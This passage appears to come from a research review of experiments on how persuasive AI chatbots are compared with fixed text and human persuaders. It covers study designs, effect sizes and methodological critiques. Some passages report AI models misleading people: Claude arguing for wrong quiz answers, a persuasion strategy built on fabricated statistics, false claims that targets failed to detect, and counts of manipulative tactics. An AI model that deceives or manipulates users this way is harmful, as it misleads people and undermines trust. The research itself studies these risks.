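| Chatbot, usual style | 821 on average | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot, short messages | 373 on average | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half of the usual spread in parents' final answers after adjusting for their first ones. The government material did at least as well as either chatbot, although every parent in a country read the same text. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions, while the government material still had a modest one. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who had received nothing. One chatbot wrote more than twice as much as the other and had a larger immediate effect, as one would expect if the amount of information matters, but the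 intervals overlap.

Part of the explanation may be that public health agencies write good leaflets, which are probably closer to the best available fixed text than 200 words from GPT-4o. The agencies' names may also have carried authority that a chatbot lacks. The conversations were also short, at three minutes, and parents wrote only 63 words on average, so the model had little to react to.

The comparison may even overstate how well the chatbots did. Thirty-nine parents in one chatbot group and 33 in the other started the second survey but left before giving a final rating, compared with nine in the group with government material. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically. Those estimates will be too high if the parents who left were the ones who most disliked arguing with a chatbot.

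*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, CHI 2026) gave every group the same minimum time instead of matching length. The 266 American participants each received one of 50 controversial topics. A control group spent at least ten minutes considering a static statement that opposed their view, and could search the web. Two other groups spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which argued the opposing side. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant.

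On a five-point scale, the views of people shown the static statement moved by 0.75 points on average, compared with 0.87 for those who debated the standard chatbot and 0.93 for those who debated the personalised one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the statement. These figures count movement in either direction, so a person whose original view became more extreme after debating the chatbot counts the same as one it persuaded.

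The sample was also too small to give a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the difference between the standard chatbot and the statement is about −0.22 to 0.46 points, or −5.5 to 11.6 when rescaled to 0 to 100. That range includes both zero and the advantage that Hackenburg and his co-authors found in Britain. The paper gives the number of people analysed as 259, but its three groups add up to 249.

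After each debate, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the topic on the basis of the conversation. The standard chatbot had moved by 1.2 points on average and the personalised one by 1.5, generally towards the participant's side. The gap between person and model fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the model moved. In closed-loop persuasion, unlike with fixed text, the target can talk the persuader out of its case. A rating after the debate doesn't prove that GPT-4o argued less forcefully during it, but a persuader that keeps conceding points will probably persuade less. Some experiments may therefore find little advantage for conversation because the model was too agreeable, even if adapting to replies is useful in itself.

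### Three small experiments

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran an experiment in Hebrew with 200 people in four groups of 50. Participants either chatted with a partner on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph by that partner on each of five policy questions. The partner was a person in two groups and a GPT-4 bot in the other two. The chatting bot adapted its style as well as its content, because a second model rewrote each message to match the participant's writing style.

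Everyone answered the same five yes-or-no questions before and after chatting with the bot or reading its paragraphs. People who chatted changed 19.2% of their answers (48 of 250), and people who read changed 18.4% (46 of 250). Havin and Kleinman conclude that the format makes no meaningful difference. But even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way. Yes-or-no answers also hide smaller shifts in opinion, and no group answered the questions twice without chatting or reading in between, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

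The total number of changed answers may also be a poor measure of persuasion. The researchers assigned the bot's opinions at random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start. Participants were more likely to change an answer when their partner disagreed with it, especially in live conversations. Conversation may therefore have pulled people towards the partner's view more than the paragraphs did, while changing about the same number of answers overall.

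In the study by Alavi and colleagues, an essay and a chatbot presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport. Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers found no significant difference in people's intention to act or in their belief that acting would help. They asked people how much their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after. People also enjoyed the chatbot more, which may have led them to overstate its influence.

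Both groups got the same facts, but chatbot users spent almost ten minutes in the session on average, while essay readers could leave after three minutes at most. On a quiz the next day, chatbot users remembered 2.9 of the five facts and essay readers 2.1. The difference could be chance because the sample was small, but it is consistent with typing replies making people pay more attention.

*Tailored Truths* (2025) reports 198 trials in which 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, on some topics and read static arguments on others. The debates were often more persuasive, but this depended on the strategy. A strategy that combined personal information with fabricated statistics was clearly more persuasive than a human-written argument. Much of that advantage could come from the fabricated statistics, which a fixed message could also include.

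### What personal data adds

Several of these experiments also varied how much information about a person the model was given beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues put personal data in the model's instructions, and also used it to train the model itself or to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several candidate replies. Personalisation increased the average persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the 8.5-point effect without it.

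An earlier experiment suggested a larger role for personal data. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant.

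A significant result for one version of GPT-4 but not the other doesn't show that personal data made it more persuasive, because the difference between the two results may still be well within chance. Testing that requires comparing the two versions directly, and each debated only about 150 people, which is too few to measure a modest difference. The format may also have made personal data more useful than it would be in an ordinary chat. Each side wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, so GPT-4 had to make its opening case before reading anything from the participant.

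In the previous section's six-objection example, an argument that matches the target's objection is worth 10 points and any other argument is worth 1. Suppose a personalised persuader knows the objection from the start, while an ordinary one has to learn it from the reply to its first message.

| Messages | Objection known in advance | Objection learned from the reply | Gain from knowing in advance |
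|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Knowing the objection in advance adds 7.5 points with a single message but nothing with two, because a second message gives the ordinary persuader time to learn the objection and use the matching argument. Reacting to replies still adds 6 points with two messages. Prior data and replies can provide the same information, so a persuader that will get it from one source gains little from the other.

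A small effect of personalisation in conversation is therefore compatible with either a large gain from adaptation or no gain, as would happen if the same arguments worked best on everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that personalisation can help only if people respond differently to different messages, and that their small effect supports theories in which people mostly respond alike. But their models could also learn about people from the replies, so the result is weak evidence for those theories.

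Personalised single messages give a better indication, because the model has no chance to learn anything later. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages did no better than generic ones. Either people don't differ much in what persuades them, or the data did not capture the differences. The data were mainly facts such as age, religion, income, party and ideology. In the driving-charge example, a model couldn't learn from these facts that the man's mother can't manage the bus to the hospital, but it could learn this from his first reply.

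A stronger test would compare single messages based on each person's own stated reasons with generic messages of the same length. The vaccine trial came close, since the chatbots had each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. However, Sehgal and colleagues did not test a chatbot without this information, so the trial can't show how much it affected persuasion.

### Which explanations each experiment leaves open

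The table shows how far each experiment separates the four channels: more information, better-chosen information, attention and being answered.

| Study | Fixed text | Held roughly equal | Channels still mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word message | The model | All four |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single message, generic or tailored | The model and the main argument | All four |
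| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | The topics and the bot's opinions | All four |
| *Tailored Truths* | Single argument by a person or a model | The debate topics | All four, plus invented statistics |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Government material of about 600 words | Minimum time and, loosely, length | Better-chosen information and being answered, plus the authority of the source |
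| Jiang and colleagues | Opposing statement, with web search | Minimum time | More information, better-chosen information and being answered |
| Alavi and colleagues | Essay | The five facts | Attention and being answered |
| Salvi and colleagues | None | The debate format | Does not compare conversation with text |

Conversation had its clearest advantage over a fixed text that takes about a minute to read. When the fixed text was about as long as the conversation, or people spent as long on it, conversation had no clear advantage in changing opinions or intentions. This suggests that much of the benefit of conversation comes from its length and the time people spend on it. But the pattern rests on only two experiments, and both differ from the British ones in subject, setting and measurement, so it could be a coincidence.

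None of these studies used a scripted sequence or a yoked replay. No experiment published in 2026 or earlier appears to have used a yoked replay to study persuasion by a language model. The closest design is the random-order control group in Brand and Stafford's vaccine study, but their chatbot did not generate new text. Nobody has measured how much of conversation's three-point advantage over a short message would remain if both groups received equally long messages and only one persuader could read the replies.

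## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

People adapt to replies too. A canvasser who hears that a voter can't afford a new charge will start talking about exemptions. Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders therefore can't measure the gain from adaptation, because both sides adapt, but they can help explain why AI persuades well. If AI uses replies better than people do, it should stay ahead when both write equally long messages at the same speed. In the one large experiment that has tried this, AI's lead disappeared.

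### Four groups of human opponents

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues consisted of four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In three experiments, the targets discussed one of ten British policy proposals, and in the fourth, the persuader asked for a charitable donation. Human persuaders logged on at set hours each day. As each target arrived, software randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control chat. The researchers didn't tell targets whether their partner was a person. Targets could leave after two turns, and conversations stopped at ten. The median policy conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

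The human persuaders had to write every message live. The software blocked pasting, to keep out text written by AI, and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the policy experiments, they had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments.

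| Human persuaders | Number | Background and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Members of an online survey panel | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Survived four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, and the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

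The human persuaders had financial incentives to perform well. The experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes from the same tiered pool as the tournament winners. AI was still more persuasive than every group. Its persuasive effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, while the canvassers' was 6.9 points in the third.

The debaters came 3.6 points closer to the AI than random laypeople did, so expertise helped. But individuals within a group hardly differed: Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between persuaders of the same kind, so someone better than 97% of their group would beat its average by only about 1.4 points. If reading people were a rare talent that mattered a lot in text chats, a few persuaders should have stood out. The 0.7-point estimate is rough, because each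 debater held only about 18 conversations.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the target's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones and 6.0 points less persuasive than AI's, even though questions and listening should benefit most from close attention to replies. This is weak evidence against the value of listening, because the category mixes listening with storytelling, and persuaders may have turned to these tactics with the people who were hardest to persuade.

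Human persuaders can be better than AI at finding out what people think, even when AI is more persuasive. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the other person. GPT-4 made more arguments, wrote four times as many sentences, and gave practical help such as the names of vegan brands. In the policy game described earlier, OpenAI's o3 also asked fewer questions than people did.

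### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, debaters received a coaching tool. Until then they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. After coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

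It is hard to say how much the coaching helped. The 4.6-point lead in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the uncoached debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, AI led by 6.0 points, which would mean the coaching helped by about two points. But the researchers didn't randomly choose who received coaching, and 43 debaters took part in the second experiment, compared with 56 in the first. If the weaker debaters dropped out, the group's average would have risen even if the coaching had no effect.

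The second experiment also included an AI that had to write like a debater. From the first experiment, the researchers took targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. They enforced the speed by holding back each AI message for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because some models wrote too much when told to keep to a word count and others wrote too little. Each day, the researchers therefore worked out a new length to ask for, so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right:

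length to ask for = (target average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Here, "share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose half are finished and the model has averaged 61 words per message:

(51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 41 words

If the model then averages 41 words in the second half, its overall average will be 51. Late corrections can be drastic. If 90% of the conversations are finished and the average is 55 words, the formula gives a length of 15 words per message. The method matches the debaters' average message length but not the lengths of individual messages, so some targets may have talked to a much terser AI than others did. The slowed AI averaged 55 words per message, against 59 for the coached debaters and 294 for the ordinary AI, which replied in less than a second.

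At this pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The two groups contained 1,396 and 1,081 conversations. If the residual standard deviation was 15 points, as assumed in the earlier sample-size calculations, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points either way, so the slowed AI might have been a point more or less persuasive than the debaters.

The tie is evidence against the idea that AI won because it was better at reading people. The two sides may still differ in this skill, since the AI might know more facts but use replies less skilfully, or the reverse.

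Slowing the AI reduced the amount of information it could give and also left it less room to respond to what people said. Acknowledging an objection in 20 words takes up 7% of a 294-word message but more than a third of a 55-word one. The rest of the shorter message can answer the objection or introduce another argument, but rarely both. An AI that was excellent at reading replies would therefore lose some of that advantage under the word limit. The experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered, because the researchers changed both together. A wait of a minute and a half between messages might weaken a conversation even if the messages were long.

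### What the claim counts can show

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims. They used an automated system to extract fact-checkable claims from the conversations and check them by searching the web. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, each with a particular kind of human persuader or version of the AI, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

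The ordinary AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. If the number of claims explains the whole difference, and every doubling of that number has the same effect, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. The 2025 experiments found a gain of 0.30 points for each extra claim, and at that rate making 25 fewer claims would have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points. The smaller loss fits diminishing returns, in which the thirtieth claim adds less than the third, although the two studies may not have counted claims in exactly the same way.

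The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the difference between human and AI persuaders nearly disappeared. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the analysis excluded the slowed AI and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included, and neither difference was statistically significant.

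These results don't prove that claims caused the persuasion, because random assignment determined whom each target talked to but not how many claims they heard. A model that makes more claims may also explain them better or answer objections more fully. The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of the variation in how much individuals moved. In the analysis of individual conversations, causation could also run the other way, because targets who are open to persuasion may find the case interesting, stay longer and therefore hear more claims.

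Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several ways that making many claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that a particular target finds convincing. This resembles the six-objection example, in which a fixed plan catches up with an adaptive one once it has gone through every argument. An AI that makes 37 claims may cover most of the common objections without working out which ones the target holds, while a person who makes 12 has to choose. Volume would then substitute for adaptation, and the ordinary AI could win while making poor use of replies.

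The targets' ratings of their partners are less clear-cut than the claim counts. Slowing the AI lowered targets' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale, which the researchers see as support for their explanation. But targets also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4. With short messages, the AI may have been worse at responding to people as well as at informing them.

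Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Targets were not good at catching false claims, even though they could reply. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether targets thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus targets chose to give to Save the Children. Each target's partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to follow a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

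Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond opinion ratings, but the cause is less clear. The experiment didn't include a slowed version of Claude, so it isn't known whether Claude would still have led at human speed. The amount of information may also have a different effect here. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Targets rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven tactics the researchers asked about, including some that Claude had no instructions to use, such as helping people plan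 how to act. But they may simply have rated everything highly because they felt convinced. The canvassers were also used to fundraising in person, not typing to strangers.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the targets again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. When the donors from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

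These figures offer a weak test of the worry that AI was more persuasive than humans because it gave people more claims than they had time to question. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much scrutiny to fade faster, so in that case the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. There is no sign of this, since the AI retained 14% of its effect and the humans retained 5%, but the remaining effects are too small to compare precisely.

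### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Another team compared AI and human persuaders on questions with correct answers. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to act as persuaders. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader chatted with a quiz taker and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The quiz taker and the persuader each wrote at least two messages. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans each won £10, twice the standard fee, so quiz takers had a financial reason to resist bad advice.

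Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Most of the difference came from wrong answers. Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose a wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, while those whom Claude tried to mislead got 55.1%.

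In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is less reliable because it used the human persuaders from the original experiment instead of new ones.

Claude's lead also shrank by about one point with each question, from about 13 points on the first, while the human persuaders did not become less effective. The fall came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for a wrong answer. Quiz takers who had already seen through one of its misleading arguments agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% for the rest. There was almost no such gap among people with human partners, so it probably arose because quiz takers learned to distrust Claude, not just because some were more sceptical to begin with. A test with only one question would have missed this adaptation by the targets.

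The explanation for Claude's success is again uncertain. The researchers estimated how much of its lead was associated with various features of the text. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14. Length accounted for 4.8 points of the lead, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so it might explain the whole lead or none of it. Words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", accounted for 1.4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7). Confident wording can't be the general explanation, because in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

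### Arguing less with an AI

Targets also behave differently with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, so the groups differed only in what they believed about their partner.

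People who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing helps protect people from persuasion because coming up with reasons for their own view strengthens it. Participants argued more when they were told that the AI could be persuaded or were given the goal of persuading it, and the AI label then lost some of its advantage. The label gave no advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

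Other evidence on the label is mixed. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports that in the GPT-4 debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to change their views. However, they formed that belief themselves, and losing an argument might have made them suspect an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations worked whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. In the quiz experiment, about half of the people with a human partner wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and they were no more or less likely to follow the partner's advice than those who thought their partner was human. But with about 160 people in each group, that comparison could have missed a difference of four points.

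*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were more willing to listen to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's result for one-way messages, but people can be willing to hear an argument without being persuaded by it. The topics may also matter, because people have less reason to defend their preferred time for exercise than a political view or a conspiracy theory they have held for years.

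If Tomaino is right, labeling a persuader as an AI makes its targets resist less but also reveal fewer of their objections, which gives it less to adapt to. In the six-objection example, uninformative replies from half of the targets halved the two-message gain from adaptation. A human persuader would face more argumentative targets, who are harder to persuade but reveal more of their objections. Comparing the two persuaders' results therefore doesn't show which of them makes better use of a given reply.

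Targets' beliefs about whether they were talking to an AI could also have affected the throughput experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell them, but instant replies of 294 words are a strong clue that the writer is an AI. In the quiz, 91% of the people who talked to Claude recognised it as an AI. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages raised its ratings for seeming human by 7.5 points. If this made targets argue back more, as Tomaino's participants did with a supposed human, some of the four points that the AI lost came from their resistance rather than from its making fewer claims.

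## Measuring belief change during the conversation

Most of the experiments described so far took one rating before the conversation and one after. Two ratings can show that a persuader moved someone, but not which message did it. Suppose the man in the driving-charge example rates the charge at 40 before the chat and 52 afterwards. The message about the exemption for hospital patients may have raised his rating by 12 points, or it may have raised it by 20 before a later message lowered it by 8. The opening figures on air pollution may also have caused the whole increase, even though he said he didn't trust them. The chatbot sent those figures before he had written anything, so in that case adapting to his replies added nothing.

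### How researchers collect and score a trajectory

Political communication researchers recorded people's reactions as they happened long before chatbots. In real-time response studies, viewers of a televised debate typically turn a dial or press buttons while they watch. In 2007, Maier and colleagues compared two such studies of a German debate. All the viewers see the same debate and none of them can influence it, so if approval drops at one moment, the candidate's last remark is a likely cause. That inference is harder to make in a chat, where people see different messages and influence them by replying. The older studies also didn't ask viewers how strongly they believed a particular claim, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* points out.

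On PersuasionTrace, an experimental platform introduced in a June 2026 paper, targets rate their agreement with a proposition on a slider from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from the persuader, and again at the end. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, explains that a slider is better than a scale with a few steps because fewer people get stuck at the top or bottom and small shifts show up. Small shifts matter here because a single message may move someone by only a few points.

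The persuader argues for the proposition if the target's first rating is 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. With s = 1 for arguing in favour and s = −1 for arguing against,

signed change = s × (later rating − earlier rating)

A positive number always means movement towards the persuader's side. Without this convention, the changes of a person who moved from 70 to 54 and another who moved from 30 to 46 would cancel out, although the persuader had moved both 16 points towards its side.

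Suppose a woman first rates the driving charge at 70. The persuader therefore argues against it, and s is −1.

| When she rates the charge | Rating | Signed change since the last rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 70 | |
| After message 1 | 64 | +6 |
| After message 2 | 46 | +18 |
| After message 3 | 51 | −5 |
| After message 4 | 54 | −3 |
| After the conversation | 54 | 0 |

The total is −1 × (54 − 70) = 16 points, and a before-and-after study would record only that. The trajectory also shows that she moved 24 points in two turns and then moved back 8.

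Even so, the 18 points are not purely the effect of message 2. Writing a reply between the two ratings may also have changed her mind, and she may still have been thinking about message 1. People also rarely give the same number twice. If each rating is typically off by 5 points in a random direction, the difference between two ratings is typically off by about 7. One person's ratings are therefore too noisy to show the effect of each message, so researchers have to average over many people.

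When the persuader is assigned to argue against a person's first rating, the formula can count chance variation as persuasion. Someone who happens to give an unusually high first rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if the conversation has no effect. An active control, such as the chats about firefighters or cats and dogs that Costello and colleagues used, corrects for this. Correcting a trajectory requires the control group to rate the proposition after every message too.

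### Trajectories from conversations with GPT-5

PersuasionTrace collected 255 completed conversations between January and May 2026, each with a different American participant. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the persuader, and its instructions limited it to 300 characters per message, or about 50 words.

| Group | People | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | Four turns of text on a general proposition |
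| Self-chosen topic | 106 | Two to ten turns on a decision in the person's own life, such as leaving a job |
| Audio | 24 | Four turns of speech |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Four turns on whether social media make people stupid |
| Control | 9 | Four turns on an unrelated topic |

The standard, self-chosen and audio groups all moved significantly further towards GPT-5's side than the control group did. But the control group had only nine people, and the researchers filled some groups at different times, so differences between groups may partly reflect who happened to take part.

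The researchers analysed the shape of the belief trajectories in the group of 84, who also answered questions about related beliefs so that the researchers could test a simulated target. A clustering algorithm divided the group into 44 people whose beliefs barely changed and 40 whose beliefs changed a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average final change was 0.039 in the first cluster and 0.437 in the second. The average for all 84 was about 0.23, which describes neither cluster well. In the second cluster, beliefs changed mostly early in the conversation, then moved part of the way back and settled.

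The two clusters are not evidence that people come in two types, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two and it would also have split a smooth range of reactions. They say the split mainly reflects how far people moved overall. People with higher first ratings were also more likely to land in the second cluster. Someone who starts at 95 has more room to come down than someone who starts at 55, and is more likely to have started there by chance. Everyone in this group also discussed the same proposition.

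Beliefs moved early in the conversation, when a persuader has little to react to, which is a reason to doubt that adaptation caused most of the change. They then drifted back, so a study that stopped after two turns would overstate the effect of a four-turn conversation.

### Why a good tactic can look bad

PersuasionTrace also tries to find out which kinds of argument work. GPT-5.1 scored each of the persuader's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. "Authority" means the persuader's own credibility, as in "I've worked in this field for 20 years". Citing other experts counts only if it makes the persuader look more credible.

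In the standard group, conversations with more appeals to authority were less persuasive. An authority score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 10 points less movement (p = 0.048). The researchers also found a negative association in 750 of the earlier debates run by Salvi and colleagues (p = 0.031). In the group of 84, appeals to authority made no significant difference, but emotional appeals were more common in the conversations that moved people far. The authority result could easily be chance, because one analysis included only 32 people and the researchers tested several tactics.

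Even a solid association wouldn't show that these appeals backfire, because an adaptive persuader chooses its tactics based on what the target says. If GPT-5 emphasizes its own credibility mainly after someone has dismissed its evidence, it will use that tactic mostly on people who are hard to persuade, and the tactic will look ineffective.

Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 receptive and 100 resistant people, and appealing to its own credibility always works 2 points better than presenting facts. The chatbot uses the credibility appeal on 20 of the receptive people and 80 of the resistant ones.

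| | Facts | Credibility appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a receptive person | 10 | 12 |
| Effect on a resistant person | 2 | 4 |
| Average if the chatbot chooses the tactic | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Average if a coin toss chooses it | 6 | 8 |

When the chatbot chooses the tactic, the better tactic looks 2.8 points worse. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a tactic that a persuader saves for people who are nearly convinced will look stronger than it is.

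*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) sets out this problem formally. A person's character shapes their replies, which shape the next message, and the same character also affects their final opinion. Fresh and Shin imagine assigning a therapist and an internet troll to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll escalates it, so the two have very different conversations under the same instructions.

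In principle, researchers could remove the bias by comparing people whose conversations had been identical up to that point, because a chatbot that sees only the text can't base its choice on anything else. But almost every transcript is unique after a few turns, so researchers have to compare conversations that are alike in only a few respects, such as how hostile the target seems. Those respects may not include whatever prompted the chatbot's choice.

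The same caution applies to other recent studies that code what persuaders do. Jiang and colleagues identified ten strategies in individual messages from debates with GPT-4o. When the model encouraged people to consider real organisations or sources, 83% changed their stance, compared with 50% when it used logical appeals. But this analysis focused on people who changed their opinion, so it can't show how often the same strategies failed with others. In the HPV vaccine trial, a model rated 23 strategies sentence by sentence, and *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) relates the ratings to parents' later intentions. The same difficulty arises when researchers compare Google DeepMind's counts of manipulative tactics with belief change.

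### Randomising the tactic at each turn

Choosing a strategy at random for each conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025 with eight strategies, removes this bias. But the model then uses the same strategy for the whole conversation, so the results can't show whether it works better early or late, or whether it works better after some kinds of reply than others. To find out, researchers can have software pick a tactic at random just before each message. The model then writes the message using that tactic, while still answering what the target has said.

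Health researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) uses HeartSteps as its example. In that trial, a phone app repeatedly decided at random whether to suggest physical activity, and the researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Such trials often randomise each person hundreds or even thousands of times, according to *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019).

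For persuasion, the effect of using tactic A instead of tactic B at turn t would be

βₜ = E[ yₜ(A) − yₜ(B) | Iₜ = 1 ]

Here yₜ(A) is the signed change in a person's rating if the persuader uses tactic A at turn t, and yₜ(B) is the change if it uses B. E means the average, and Iₜ = 1 restricts it to people still talking at turn t. Because the choice of tactic is random, comparing people who got A with those who got B estimates this average.

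Statisticians call βₜ a causal excursion effect, because it compares two departures from the trial's schedule at a single point. Up to turn t, the tactics follow the random schedule the researchers chose, so the result depends on that schedule, as *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains. If half of all messages are emotional appeals, βₜ at turn 6 is the effect of one more emotional appeal on people who have probably heard two or three already. A persuader that rarely used them might get a different result.

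The average effect can also hide what matters most for adaptation. Suppose half the targets raise an objection before the second message, and software then randomly chooses between facts and a personal story.

| Target's last reply | Facts | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | 2 | 6 |
| No objection | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Each tactic averages 5 points when used on everyone. A persuader that told a story after an objection and gave facts otherwise would average (6 + 8) ÷ 2 = 7 points. The 2-point difference is the gain from fitting the tactic to the reply. It is only part of the gain from adaptation, because the persuader also adapts the wording of both kinds of message to the target.

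Fresh and Shin recommend this kind of turn-level randomisation and relate it to sequential multiple assignment randomised trials. Medical researchers use these trials to compare treatment rules, such as changing a drug if the patient hasn't improved after a month. A persuasion study could compare "change tactics if the rating hasn't moved" with a fixed order of tactics.

Such a study can be fairly small because each person supplies several comparisons. If signed changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 700 messages per tactic to detect a 1.5-point difference between two tactics. With four turns each, 350 people would be enough if one person's changes are roughly independent of each other.

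Randomising the tactic can also change other features of the messages. A model that has to tell a story may also write more and make fewer factual claims, and either could cause a difference in ratings. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling. Researchers can hold length constant and count the claims, or they can have the software choose among prewritten messages, though this makes the conversation less natural. They also need to look beyond the next rating, since a tactic could produce a jump that later disappears. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends the method to long-term outcomes.

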